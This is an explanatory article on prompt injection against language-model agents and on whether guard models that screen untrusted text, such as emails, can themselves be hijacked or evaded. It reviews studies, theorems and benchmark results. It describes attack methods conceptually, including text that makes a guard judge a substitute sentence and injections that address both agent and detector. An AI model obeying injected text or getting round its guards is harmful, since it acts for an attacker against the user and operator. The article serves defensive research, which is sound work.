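# Can a prompt-injection scanner be injected? Attacks on guards for language-model agents, and what signed prompts can do

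## Agents, prompt injection and the guard that reads first

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can search a mailbox, browse the web or run commands on a computer, and as it works it reads text from many sources, including strangers. Prompt injection is text from these sources that makes the model obey the text's author instead of the operator who runs the agent or the user it works for. Many operators therefore add a guard, a separate model or classifier that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions.

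A guard that checks a stranger's text reads the same material as the agent, and by 2022 critics of AI filters were objecting that it might share the agent's weakness. Can that text mislead the guard? If the operator authenticates the guard's instructions cryptographically, so that any tampering can be detected, does that stop the text from misleading it?

### One message, from arrival to action

One example of an agent is an email assistant that a company operates and an employee has given access to her mailbox. A guard scans each message before the assistant gets it. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides such an assistant into a language model, a framework and a mail service. The model interprets the request and decides on the next step, but doesn't act on the mailbox directly. The framework, ordinary software around the model, assembles prompts and carries out tool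 calls. The mail service stores, searches, sends and deletes messages.

Now a message arrives from an unknown sender. The mail service stores it, and nothing more happens until the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The framework passes her request to the model, which produces a search call. The framework runs the search, and the mail service returns the text of the new messages. The framework then copies each message into the guard prompt, which holds the operator's instructions on the guard's task, its policy and the form of its answer. If the guard clears the message, the framework adds it to the agent's input. The agent then produces either a summary or another tool call. A tool call is only text containing a tool's name and arguments, but the framework parses that text and, unless something stops it, sends or deletes mail with the employee's permissions.

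Wu and colleagues write the agent's situation at step *t* as *C*ₜ = ⟨*P*, *I*, *M*ₜ, Ω⟩, where *P* is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the agent), *I* is the user's instruction, *M*ₜ is the mailbox content retrieved so far and Ω is the set of tools. They assume an attacker who knows only the victim's address and can write only into *M*ₜ. But the agent chooses its action based on all of *C*ₜ at once, and the permissions of the tools in Ω determine how much damage an attack can do.

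For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated assistant of this kind, and 839 participants tried to make it send an unauthorised email. An attack succeeded only if the search returned the attacker's message, the guard failed to detect it and the model called the sending tool with the right arguments. The researchers chose email because such attacks were already possible in real products. Microsoft had issued a vulnerability notice for an email-based injection in its Copilot assistant.

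### One sequence of tokens

The framework stores the system prompt, the user's request and the retrieved email as separate pieces of data, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that language models process. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly released models, explains how software uses a chat template to join them. The software takes a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and converts it into one sequence, with control tokens that mark the structure. The format can differ even between models built on the same base model. Of two models built on Mistral-7B, one encloses each user message between an opening and a closing marker, while the other puts a marker for the speaker's role in front of every message.

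OpenAI's documentation of the harmony format, which its openly released gpt-oss models use, gives a complete worked example. Each message consists of a reserved token (number 200006 in the model's vocabulary), a header with the role, a second reserved token, the content and a closing token. OpenAI ranks the five roles, from highest to lowest priority when instructions conflict, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In the email example, the operator's standing instructions would be a developer message, the request for a summary a user message, and the stranger's email a tool message, which ranks lowest. Once the search returns the email, the framework runs the whole conversation through the model again, including the earlier reasoning, the tool call and now the email.

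Role labels influence a model because training ties them to behaviour. Hugging Face warns that the wrong control tokens make a chat model perform drastically worse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing only the role label around a text affected how often models openly flagged an error in it.

The influence is a learned tendency, though, and nothing enforces it. An operating system's file permissions block a forbidden write whatever the file contains, but no such check exists between a tool message and the model's next token. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) likewise argues that labels and delimiters are not a complete security boundary, because trusted and untrusted tokens pass through the same inference.

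Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure how weak the tendency can be. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, a probe, to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the trace that the label leaves. The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. The wording of the text outweighed its label in all four models tested, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the probe still gave "user" a probability of 76–88% and "tool" at most 20%.

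In 1,000 attempts by Ye and colleagues to make an agent leak a file through a web page, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands that registered least as user text to 70% for those that registered most. In another of their tests, simple injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one. They think the models resisted because they had learned to recognise familiar attacks, not because of the tool label. Their probe results are consistent with this explanation, but they cover only mid-sized models and patterns that a linear classifier can detect.

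### Where a guard can sit, and what it can be

An operator can place a guard before content enters the agent, before an action runs, or before output leaves.

A content guard is a guard that reads the untrusted material itself. In the set-up that *INFUSE* (2026) tests, the framework sends every piece of untrusted text to a guard model with a yes/no question about whether the text tries to override instructions. It replaces anything the guard flags with a fixed placeholder. The email assistant would then receive the placeholder instead of the stranger's message when summarising the morning's mail.

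An action guard judges the tool calls that the agent proposes. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses one guard prompt to judge whether text returned by a tool works as a live instruction to the assistant, and another to judge whether a proposed operation advances the user's task. The second is often easier to judge, since a request for a summary gives no reason to forward a contract to an outside address. But an action guard may still read the attacker's text. *From Shield to Target* (2026) defines an agent guard's input as the proposed action together with the trajectory so far, which in the email example includes the email.

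Output guards run last, after the agent has produced its response. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) pairs a check on the incoming request with a check on whether the finished response stays within the agent's assigned function. In the email assistant, the second check could catch a summary that passes on a fraudulent link, but it would run too late to stop the agent from deleting a message.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards against attempts to make a model break its safety rules, sorts them by construction into rules, trained models and prompted language models. Rules test fixed features such as keywords, tool names or permissions. They are fast and predictable but don't take context into account. A trained classifier scores the text, and the system blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold the operator sets. A classifier can also use a language model's activations instead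 of the words. TaskTracker, one of the guards in the LLMail-Inject challenge, compares the activations before and after the model processes the email and looks for signs that the task has drifted. A prompted language model receives a policy in plain language and generates a verdict, often after writing out its reasoning.

The choice between a prompted guard and a trained classifier is partly a trade-off between detection and speed. Singapore's government technology agency runs a prompted guard for public-service chatbots. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) compared it with alternatives on 770 harmless prompts and 159 attacks. The prompted model, a small version of Google's Gemini, flagged 87% of the attacks. Meta's PromptGuard, a trained classifier, flagged 16% in roughly a fortieth of the time. The attacks had been tuned against the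 chatbots, not the guard, so the 87% figure doesn't show how well the guard would detect attacks designed to evade it.

Real products mix these types. *guardscope* (2026) includes LlamaFirewall and GuardAgent among its examples. LlamaFirewall combines an attack detector, a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scan of the code the agent writes. GuardAgent uses a language model to turn a safety requirement into program code that then checks the agent's actions.

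### Hijacking and evasion

A content guard built on a language model has its own token sequence, which contains the guard prompt with the stranger's email inside it. The email can defeat the guard in two different ways.

Suppose the email reads like a routine note from a colleague who wants a document sent to an outside partner, and the guard classifies it as safe. This is evasion, in which the guard performs its own task on the right text but misclassifies it. Many of the successful entries in LLMail-Inject looked like ordinary office mail.

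Now suppose the email also contains text that makes the guard judge a harmless sentence instead of the email. The guard returns "safe", which is correct for that sentence. This is hijacking, in which untrusted text changes which task the guard performs or which text it judges. A guard with perfect judgement would stop every evasion but could still be hijacked, because it would be judging the wrong text.

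Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found a way to tell from a guard's verdicts whether it had obeyed the attacker or judged the wrong text. He mainly studied Shieldstral, a small guard model whose prompt has separate fields for the level of strictness, a yes/no safety question and the text under review. The attacker can write only in the last field. Kanwat kept the attack fixed and varied the substitute text that the guard ended up judging. The guard cleared every harmful request in the comparison when the substitute was harmless, and none when the substitute was itself harmful. A guard that had obeyed the attacker would have cleared the requests in both cases.

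Injection and evasion are not always this easy to separate. When the substitute was only mildly suspicious, the original request still raised the score. Kanwat also attributes part of the attack's success on another guard model, ShieldGemma, to plain evasion.

### What the measures count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it depends heavily on what a study counts as an attempt and as the goal. In the first phase of the LLMail-Inject challenge, about 3,000 of some 371,000 submissions (less than 1%) got past every stage. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the challenge on GPT-4o, 58% succeeded. The challenge figure includes every failed draft, and an attack had to get past a guard to succeed. The replay used finished attacks and measured only whether they led to unauthorised tool calls.

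Studies of guards often measure only whether an attack gets past the guard. Wang and colleagues report a separate "pass guardrail rate" for attacks that the guard lets through, regardless of how the model behind it responds. Kanwat's bypass rate is narrower because it covers only the harmful requests that the guard flags when there is no attack. ShieldGemma missed 72% of the harmful test items before any attack, so its bypass rate excludes those items.

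The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a guard flags. Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned their classifiers to keep it below 5%. In a mailbox where one message in 1,000 carries an attack, a guard with a 5% rate flags about 50 harmless messages for each attack. Business email is also full of instructions, and Le and colleagues deliberately included legitimate commands that resemble attacks among their harmless prompts.

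An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to its responses. The LLMail-Inject participants nearly fit this description. The organisers told them how each defence worked, gave feedback on every submission and did not penalise failure, but withheld the system prompt and the exact delimiters around the emails. Kanwat's adaptive attacker has more access, including the guard's weights and scores. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of old attacks is much weaker evidence that a defence works than the same rate against either of these attackers.

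### Signatures and authentication codes

A digital signature uses a private key, which the operator keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the operator shares. To sign a text *m*, software computes a short signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which accepts or rejects the signature. Verification fails if even one character of *m* has changed, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new text without the private key.

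A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job to a signature, but with one shared secret key *k*. The maker computes a tag MAC(*k*, *m*) for the message *m*, and the verifier recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. This is faster than a signature, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so the tag cannot prove to an outsider which key holder wrote the text. A MAC therefore suits an operator who controls both the maker and the verifier, while a signature suits a vendor who writes a guard prompt for many customers to check.

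In the email example, a gateway does the checking. This is ordinary software outside the model that assembles prompts, verifies signatures and enforces decisions. The gateway loads the guard prompt and verifies it, stopping if the check fails. Otherwise, it inserts the stranger's email and sends the combined text to the guard as tokens. Some designs also mark the email's start and end with boundary tokens, reserved symbols that ordinary text cannot produce. The operator's signature does not cover the email. The stranger could sign the email with their own key, but it could still be an attack, because a valid signature would establish only who wrote it and that nobody had altered it since.

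## Why a guard can share the weakness it looks for

In September 2022, when the term "prompt injection" was new, one of the most common proposals for stopping it was to have a second model screen the text. Simon Willison, a software developer, called the idea "fundamentally flawed" in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022). His argument was roughly as follows.

1. The proposed detector is a language model.
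2. It has to read the attacker's text, and that text sits in the same prompt as the detector's own instructions.
3. Text in a prompt can change what a language model does, and nobody understands these models well enough to rule this out for any particular text.
4. So an attacker can write text that addresses the detector as well as the agent.
5. Attackers look for gaps until they find one, so a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough.
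6. So a language-model detector can't make the system secure.

Willison's example, a single text by Marco Bueno, gave the main model an order and also asked the detector to report that it had found nothing. Willison doesn't describe a test of it against a working detector.

Lines 1 to 4 show only that an attack on the detector is possible, not how often one would succeed. The conclusion also depends on line 5, which counts anything short of a guarantee as a failure. Willison relaxed this standard later in the same article, where he allowed that a 95% effective defence may be enough for some applications.

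He also complained about false positives. Early web forums deleted anything that looked like HTML to block attacks, so nobody could use them to discuss HTML. A translation service with an injection filter would likewise refuse to translate an article about prompt injection.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took his standard from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname by pasting whatever the visitor types into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the query does, and perhaps read or alter the whole database.

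Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with a gap where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database engine works out what the query does without looking at the surname, so it can only treat the visitor's text as a value to search for. Programmers sometimes forget to do this, but Willison argued that the fix is then obvious and certain to work.

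He wanted the same enforced separation for language models, with one parameter for instructions and another for untrusted input, which the model would treat independently. Most vendors later added a separate system prompt, but Willison noted in an August 2024 update that system prompts had not proved fully reliable. The vendor's interface keeps instructions and input separate, but the chat template then joins them into one sequence of tokens.

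The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect a similar fix. A SQL database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a fix can enforce a real distinction between the two. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has no such distinction. Detecting injections, marking the data and training models to prefer instructions are all attempts to add one. He therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

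David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. The stranger isn't allowed to delete the employee's mail, but the email assistant is, so the stranger tries to get the assistant to do it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model stays confusable. A content guard built on a language model is also a deputy, since it has the power to approve messages.

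Willison and David C agree that prompt injection has no sure fix like the one for SQL injection. Willison still asked vendors to build such a fix, though he suspected it was very hard. David C advises developers to assume the weakness will remain when they design systems.

### A narrower task, no tools and a short answer

A defender of guards can reply that a guard is a much smaller target than an agent. The operator gives it one question, two possible answers, and no tools.

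The narrow task makes an attack harder because the stranger's text has to get past the guard and then redirect the agent, and wording that achieves one may spoil the other. The guard prompt can also include a warning to expect hostile text. Tests of PromptArmor, a guard made by prompting an off-the-shelf model, suggest that a model can be open to injection and still be good at detecting it. But a guard with a narrow task can still be hijacked, as Kanwat showed with Shieldstral, which only answers a yes/no safety question about one field of its prompt.

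A hijacked guard that has no tools can't delete mail itself. The worst it can do is clear a message it should have blocked. The system is then as exposed as it would be with no guard, or more exposed if the operator trusted the guard enough to give the agent wider permissions.

A gateway can accept only "safe" or "unsafe" from the guard and block if it gets anything else. This prevents the guard from passing the attacker's words on to the agent. It doesn't protect the verdict, because the attacker wants the guard to answer "safe", which is permitted.

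All three replies reduce the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does if it succeeds, but none refutes line 4 of the argument. The argument doesn't apply to a guard that never reads the stranger's text, such as a fixed rule about which tools may run.

### Whether two models make the same mistakes

The operator could also choose a different model for the guard than for the agent, hoping that a text which fools one will not fool the other. How much this helps depends on how much the two models' failures overlap, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

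Suppose 1,000 injections arrive, and the agent on its own would follow 200 of them. With a guard in front,

successful injections = 1,000 × P(agent follows) × P(guard misses, given that the agent follows).

Suppose the agent would follow 200 injections. If the guard misses 5% of injections regardless of whether the agent would follow them, 10 of the 200 get past it. But if the guard misses 60% of the 200, because wording that works on the agent also tends to work on the guard, 120 get past.

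The overall miss rate can hide this. If the second guard catches all 800 of the injections the agent would have ignored anyway, it misses 120 in 1,000, and its operator can truthfully report that it detects 88% of attacks. If the guard's failures were independent of the agent's, the same 12% miss rate would let 24 attacks succeed instead of 120. An attacker who finds one of the 120 can send it again, to the same user or to others on the same system.

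Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this kind of overlap for action guards. Yang tested four language models acting as judges and a rule layer of 174 text patterns on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a guard should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1% would have got past both judges, but 5.2%, or 29 actions, did. Each judge therefore missed about half of the actions that the other missed. The rule layer missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both it and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

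To compare combinations, Yang converts a joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln *P*(all miss) / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two fully independent layers give *n* = 2. The two judges above give ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rule layer with one judge 1.8 to 2.1.

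Using judges from different vendors helped little. Pairs from different companies looked somewhat more independent than pairs from the same company, but about half of that difference disappeared when Yang stopped counting a referral to a human as a catch. Yang also tried a judge from a third vendor, with a complete record of which model version had answered, and reports no cross-vendor advantage for it.

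These results fit the pessimistic version of the invented example, but they don't supply its missing number. Yang's judges all did the same job on the same actions, whereas an agent and its content guard do different things with an email. Some actions are also hard to judge, and Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess overlap to this difficulty, depending on the method. The study also had no attacker who adapted to the judges. It does show that an operator can't assume a guard is independent of the agent just because it comes from a different company.

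An independent guard also helps little if it is weak. Yang's rule layer missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud systems and infrastructure, an area its rules did not cover. Adding cloud rules cut its overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules stopped none of the actions that all the judges in any group of three had missed.

### The inseparability theorem

Researchers have tried to make Willison's demand for separation precise. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) defines a separation score that compares a model's responses to a short probe text when it is placed among the instructions and when it is placed in the data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) reports that no model evaluated in the 2024 paper scored high, and claims to prove that perfect separation is impossible in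 models of the usual design.

Their theorem applies to a system that meets three conditions:

- The model processes trusted instructions and untrusted content through the same internal representations.
- Nothing in the architecture enforces a permanent, unforgeable distinction between them.
- The model's decisions about refusals, tools, routing and memory come out of that shared computation.

A guard that reads an email and generates a verdict meets all three. Pant and colleagues then define a property that such a system ought to have, which they call semantic-faithful control. Let *s* be the trusted text (here the guard prompt) and *u* the untrusted text (the email). *Y*(*s*‖*u*) is the model's probability distribution over actions when it reads the two joined together, and Π keeps only the part of that distribution that concerns control decisions, such as the verdict. The property is

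if *u* ≡ *u*′, then Π*Y*(*s*‖*u*) = Π*Y*(*s*‖*u*′),

where *u* ≡ *u*′ means that the two texts have the same content for the task and differ only in how they express or encode it. A guard with this property would give the same verdict on an email however the stranger had dressed it up. The theorem states that no mechanism working only inside the shared computation can guarantee the property for all inputs.

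The proof begins with the problem of telling whose text is whose. A defence inside the model would have to work out from an internal representation whether it came from the operator or the stranger. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It equals 1 when the two never overlap and 0 when they are identical, so perfect recognition requires no overlap at all. At the model's input there plainly is overlap, because a word such as "please" has the same embedding (the vector that represents a token) whoever wrote it. In three tokenizers, between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in user messages.

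Pant and colleagues assume but do not prove that the two groups overlap deeper in the model, where each representation also reflects its context. They measured the distance between the groups in one model and found them only partly separated, but this does not prove overlap, because groups can be close together without sharing any points. The experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which a text's wording outweighed its role label, supports the assumption better.

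The transformer then uses attention to combine information from different positions in the text. At each position where the model forms a decision, attention computes a weighted sum, which Pant and colleagues split into a part from trusted positions and a part from untrusted ones. If the untrusted part had zero weight everywhere, the guard couldn't read the email. So in any working guard, the untrusted text contributes to the computation that produces the verdict.

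Finally, a stranger can express the same content in an unlimited number of ways, but training covers only a finite number of them. Correct verdicts on the training examples therefore don't guarantee a correct verdict on a version the model has never seen.

The proof's conclusion that the property fails for some unseen version is too strong, because a verdict that training can't guarantee may still be right. For example, a guard that answered "unsafe" to everything after training would be useless, but it would satisfy the equation. The argument supports only the narrower claim that training on examples can't provide a guarantee by itself. This is a more exact form of Willison's complaint that nobody can know whether an AI-based patch is fully reliable.

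The property also requires that a guard's verdicts be consistent, not that they be correct. A guard could have it and still mark every version of a fraudulent email as safe if the email reads like ordinary office business.

Pant and colleagues' own experiment adds little evidence. They tried five kinds of injection on two small models, and both refused every time. The length and wording of the refusals changed, but the researchers concede that this doesn't violate the property. They cite stronger evidence from earlier work, in which other researchers found meaningless strings of text that made several models comply with requests they had otherwise refused.

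The theorem does not apply to three designs. A system could process instructions and untrusted content in separate encoders connected only by a restricted interface. It could restrict attention so that untrusted text cannot affect control decisions. Or it could leave decisions about tools to a policy engine outside the model. The theorem does apply to a guard that is itself a language model and reads the email, even though the guard is outside the agent, because its verdict also comes from a shared computation.

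Pant and colleagues also name *ASIDE* (2025) as an early example of the separation they call for. It applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that the surrounding software has labelled as data, so the same word has one vector in an instruction and another in an email. This removes the overlap at the input and may make separation easier to learn. But the email's tokens still reach the verdict through attention, which is the path that Pant and colleagues' proof relies on, and they argue that knowing a token's origin doesn't cancel its influence.

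*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a different impossibility result, for defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Such a defence can't have three properties at once: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and every output is safe. The proof treats prompts as points in a connected space. A continuous rewriting that leaves all the safe points unchanged must also leave unchanged some points on the edge of the safe region, where the risk score exactly equals the threshold. The result explicitly excludes classifiers that reject inputs, so it doesn't apply to a guard that only blocks emails.

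### The decidability theorem

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a perfect guard could exist. Their guard sees a prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. A policy is a set *B* of forbidden outputs, and a guard is exact if it blocks everything in *B* and passes everything else. They assume that the guard is computable, meaning it always finishes with an answer, and that the model could produce any finite string.

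Under these assumptions, an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a given string belongs to *B*. If *B* is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

An algorithm that decides *B* can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that an exact guard exists and take any string *w*. We can search through all prompts and random seeds until the model produces *w*, and the search must end because the model can produce every string. We can then tell from the guard's verdict on that prompt and *w* whether *w* is in *B*, so this procedure decides *B*. A guard that made only finitely many mistakes could be made exact with a list of corrections, so any guard for an undecidable policy must make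 infinitely many mistakes.

One undecidable policy is "forbid any program that would delete the mailbox when run". Given any program *P*, we can write a new one that first runs *P* without letting it touch the mailbox and then, if *P* finishes, deletes the mailbox. The new program breaks the policy if and only if *P* finishes. An exact guard would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

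The theorem holds for every computable guard, whether it uses rules or a language model. It therefore doesn't support the claim that a guard shares the agent's weakness, because the difficulty comes from the policy and would remain even if the guard were immune to injection. Amer and colleagues also say that susceptibility to prompt injection doesn't establish the assumptions of their proofs. One proof assumes a reader that executes any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and an agent that reads documents doesn't meet that assumption.

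Despite the theorem, an exact guard exists in principle for real models, because they stop at some maximum length and so have only finitely many possible outputs. However, if the policy is undecidable, no single method can construct the right guard for every maximum length. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any fixed distribution of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted.

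But an attacker doesn't draw inputs from a fixed distribution. If a fraction α of uses are attacks, each attack gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, no matter how low the average error is.

A monitor can also enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions exactly, if it checks every action beforehand and can block it. In the email example, a gateway could refuse every call to the delete tool without predicting what any message will make the agent do. A rule against sending confidential information is harder to enforce, because the gateway would have to classify the text being sent.

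In the NCSC's advice, David C likewise recommends using ordinary, non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can do, rather than relying on keeping malicious text away from the model. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the email assistant would lose its tools for sending and deleting the employee's mail as soon as the framework gave it the stranger's message.

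## Tests of guards built by prompting a language model

The theoretical arguments don't establish how often a prompted guard fails, so researchers have measured it. The guards detected anywhere from almost none to almost all of the attacks, depending on the model, the guard prompt and the attacks tested.

### PromptArmor

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, turned ordinary chat models into guards using only a guard prompt. In the email example, the framework would send each retrieved message to the guard to check for an injected prompt. If the guard detects one, it copies out the injected text. Ordinary software then finds and deletes that passage from the message and gives the rest to the agent. The guard's copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software matches the words in order and allows any characters between them.

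The employee can then still get a summary of the harmless part of the message, which she would lose if the guard blocked the whole message. But a hijacked PromptArmor could do more harm than a guard that only answers yes or no, because its answer determines which text the software deletes.

Shi and colleagues tested the guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that handle banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks. AgentDojo plants injections in the data the agents retrieve, and pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 scenarios. The agent ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers tried four well-known attack wordings in each scenario and counted the attack as successful if any wording made the agent carry out the attacker's whole task. The table also includes a trained classifier from ProtectAI for comparison.

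| Guard | Attacks missed | False positive rate | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor, o4-mini | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 22.0% | 28.4% | 18.9% | 29.7% |

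As an agent, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's task in more than half of the scenarios, but as a guard it missed only about one contaminated text in 800. This is good evidence that a guard can succeed where an agent built on the same model fails.

All four wordings were aimed at an agent, though. The guard read the same text, so any of them might have hijacked it by accident, but this seldom if ever happened. The test included no text meant to change the guard's own answer, which is the case Willison's argument was about.

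### Why simpler guard prompts failed

Earlier researchers had concluded that prompting an ordinary model to detect injections doesn't work. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) tested this with a prompt that asked GPT-4 whether it would allow a text to be sent to a chatbot. GPT-4 flagged all of the attacks, but also 15% to 93% of the clean texts, depending on the kind of text. The rates were highest for collections containing hate speech (93%) and spam (83%). GPT-4 may have been flagging unpleasant content, since the prompt didn't mention injected instructions.

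A better question doesn't help if the model is too weak. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, whether texts contained injected instructions. It flagged 89% to 100% of the clean texts.

Shi and colleagues saw the opposite failure in GPT-3.5, which at first missed 60% of attacks and flagged almost no harmless inputs. When asked, the model could not explain what prompt injection was. Adding a definition to the guard prompt reduced the share of missed attacks to 16% but raised the false positive rate from 0.06% to 11%. Newer models did equally well with or without the definition.

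Model size also affected accuracy in the tests of Qwen3, a family of open models. The version with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 63% of clean texts when it answered directly, and missed 76% of attacks when it reasoned first. The 8-billion version missed 27% of attacks when it answered directly and 16% when it reasoned first. The 32-billion version made almost no errors of either kind, with or without reasoning.

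GPT-4.1 might have done well because it had seen AgentDojo in training. Shi and colleagues checked by giving it the beginning of each AgentDojo text and comparing its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations were close enough to count as memorised. This makes word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation, but a model can learn to recognise a common style of attack without memorising specific examples. GPT-3.5 is a cleaner test because it came out before AgentDojo. It missed 16% of the attacks.

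### An automated attacker against PromptArmor

Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor with AgentVigil, a program that generates new attack templates and refines them based on how often they succeed. They ran it once against undefended agents and once against agents with PromptArmor, and kept the five most successful templates from each run. Attacks using the templates from the undefended run succeeded 70% of the time without PromptArmor and 0% with it. Attacks using the templates from the run against PromptArmor succeeded 37% of the time without it and 0.3% with it.

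In the test with the templates from the undefended run, the guard missed 4.9% of the contaminated texts, but no attack succeeded because the agent resisted all of those texts. In the pessimistic calculation, by contrast, the two models' failures overlap.

The test is weaker evidence about a determined attacker. AgentVigil improves its templates by learning from successful attacks, and very few succeeded against PromptArmor, so its search may have stalled. A person who knew the guard prompt could try to mislead the guard directly, without starting from attacks that already worked on the agent.

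### Known-answer detection

A guard can also test for injection without being asked about it. Known-answer detection gives a model a simple task with an answer the operator already knows, adds the untrusted text, and checks whether the model still does the task. In the email example, the steps are:

1. The gateway draws a random secret *k*, such as seven letters.
2. It writes a detection instruction *d*, which tells the model to repeat *k* once and ignore the text that follows.
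3. It adds the email *x* and sends the combined text to the detection model *g*.
4. It searches the model's answer for *k*. If *k* is missing, it flags the email. If *k* is there, it clears the email.

In symbols, the gateway flags an email *x* if *k* ∉ *g*(*d*‖*x*), meaning that the detection model's output doesn't contain the secret. An injection that hijacks the model should stop it from repeating the secret, so the scheme uses the model's vulnerability to detect injections without asking it to judge the email.

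If the secret appears, the email did not take over the detection model, because the secret would be missing if it had. But the operator wants to know whether the email is safe for the agent, and the secret shows this only if any text able to take over the agent would also take over the detection model. The agent has different instructions and may run on a different model, so an email can redirect the agent while leaving the detection instruction in force.

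Making the secret random prevents the stranger from writing it into the email. It doesn't supply the missing premise, because the detection model has the secret in its own prompt and can repeat it whatever the email contains.

The 2023 benchmark found cases of this even though no attacker was trying to beat the scheme. With GPT-4 as the detection model, the scheme missed at most 12% of the strongest attacks, and its only false alarms were on 7% of the clean texts in the hate-speech collection. But on texts for a grammar-correction task, it missed 53%, 76% and 86% of three simpler kinds of attack. Most of those missed attacks still worked when GPT-4 was the target. In those cases, the same model followed the detection instruction but abandoned the grammar instruction when it read the same text.

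Liu and colleagues tried to close this gap by training the detection model to be easier to hijack. Let ℓ be a loss that is small when the model's answer is close to the secret. Their training minimises

−(average ℓ on contaminated texts) + β × (average ℓ on clean texts),

where β sets the balance between the two aims. The model learns to lose the secret when a text contains an injection and to repeat it otherwise. After each round of training, the researchers generate new contaminated texts designed to get past the current version, so that it also learns from adaptive attacks.

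In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, untrained Mistral-7B flagged 1% to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of attacks. The trained version, DataSentinel, flagged at most 1% and missed at most 1%. It also did well against adaptive attacks, except when the application's task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text. In that case it missed 87% of the attacks. Liu and colleagues explain that such an attack needs to change only the answer, not the task. This is evasion, because it gives a detector that looks for a change of task little to find.

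DataSentinel did much worse on data from other researchers. In Shi and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, it flagged 0.1% of clean texts but missed 49% of the contaminated ones. Later in 2025, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* presented an adaptive attack on the known-answer scheme. The attack cut detection to as low as 0% and misled the target model 91% of the time, without access to the model's internals.

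### CourtGuard

*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) has one model argue that a text is harmless and another argue that it is an injection. A third model reads both arguments and decides. The paper compares this setup with a single judge, using three models small enough to run on a local computer: Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Phi-4-mini.

On 330 harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection of prompts that contain words typical of attacks, the court reduced Gemma's false positive rate from 42% to 26% and Llama's from 9% to 5%. Phi's stayed at 1%.

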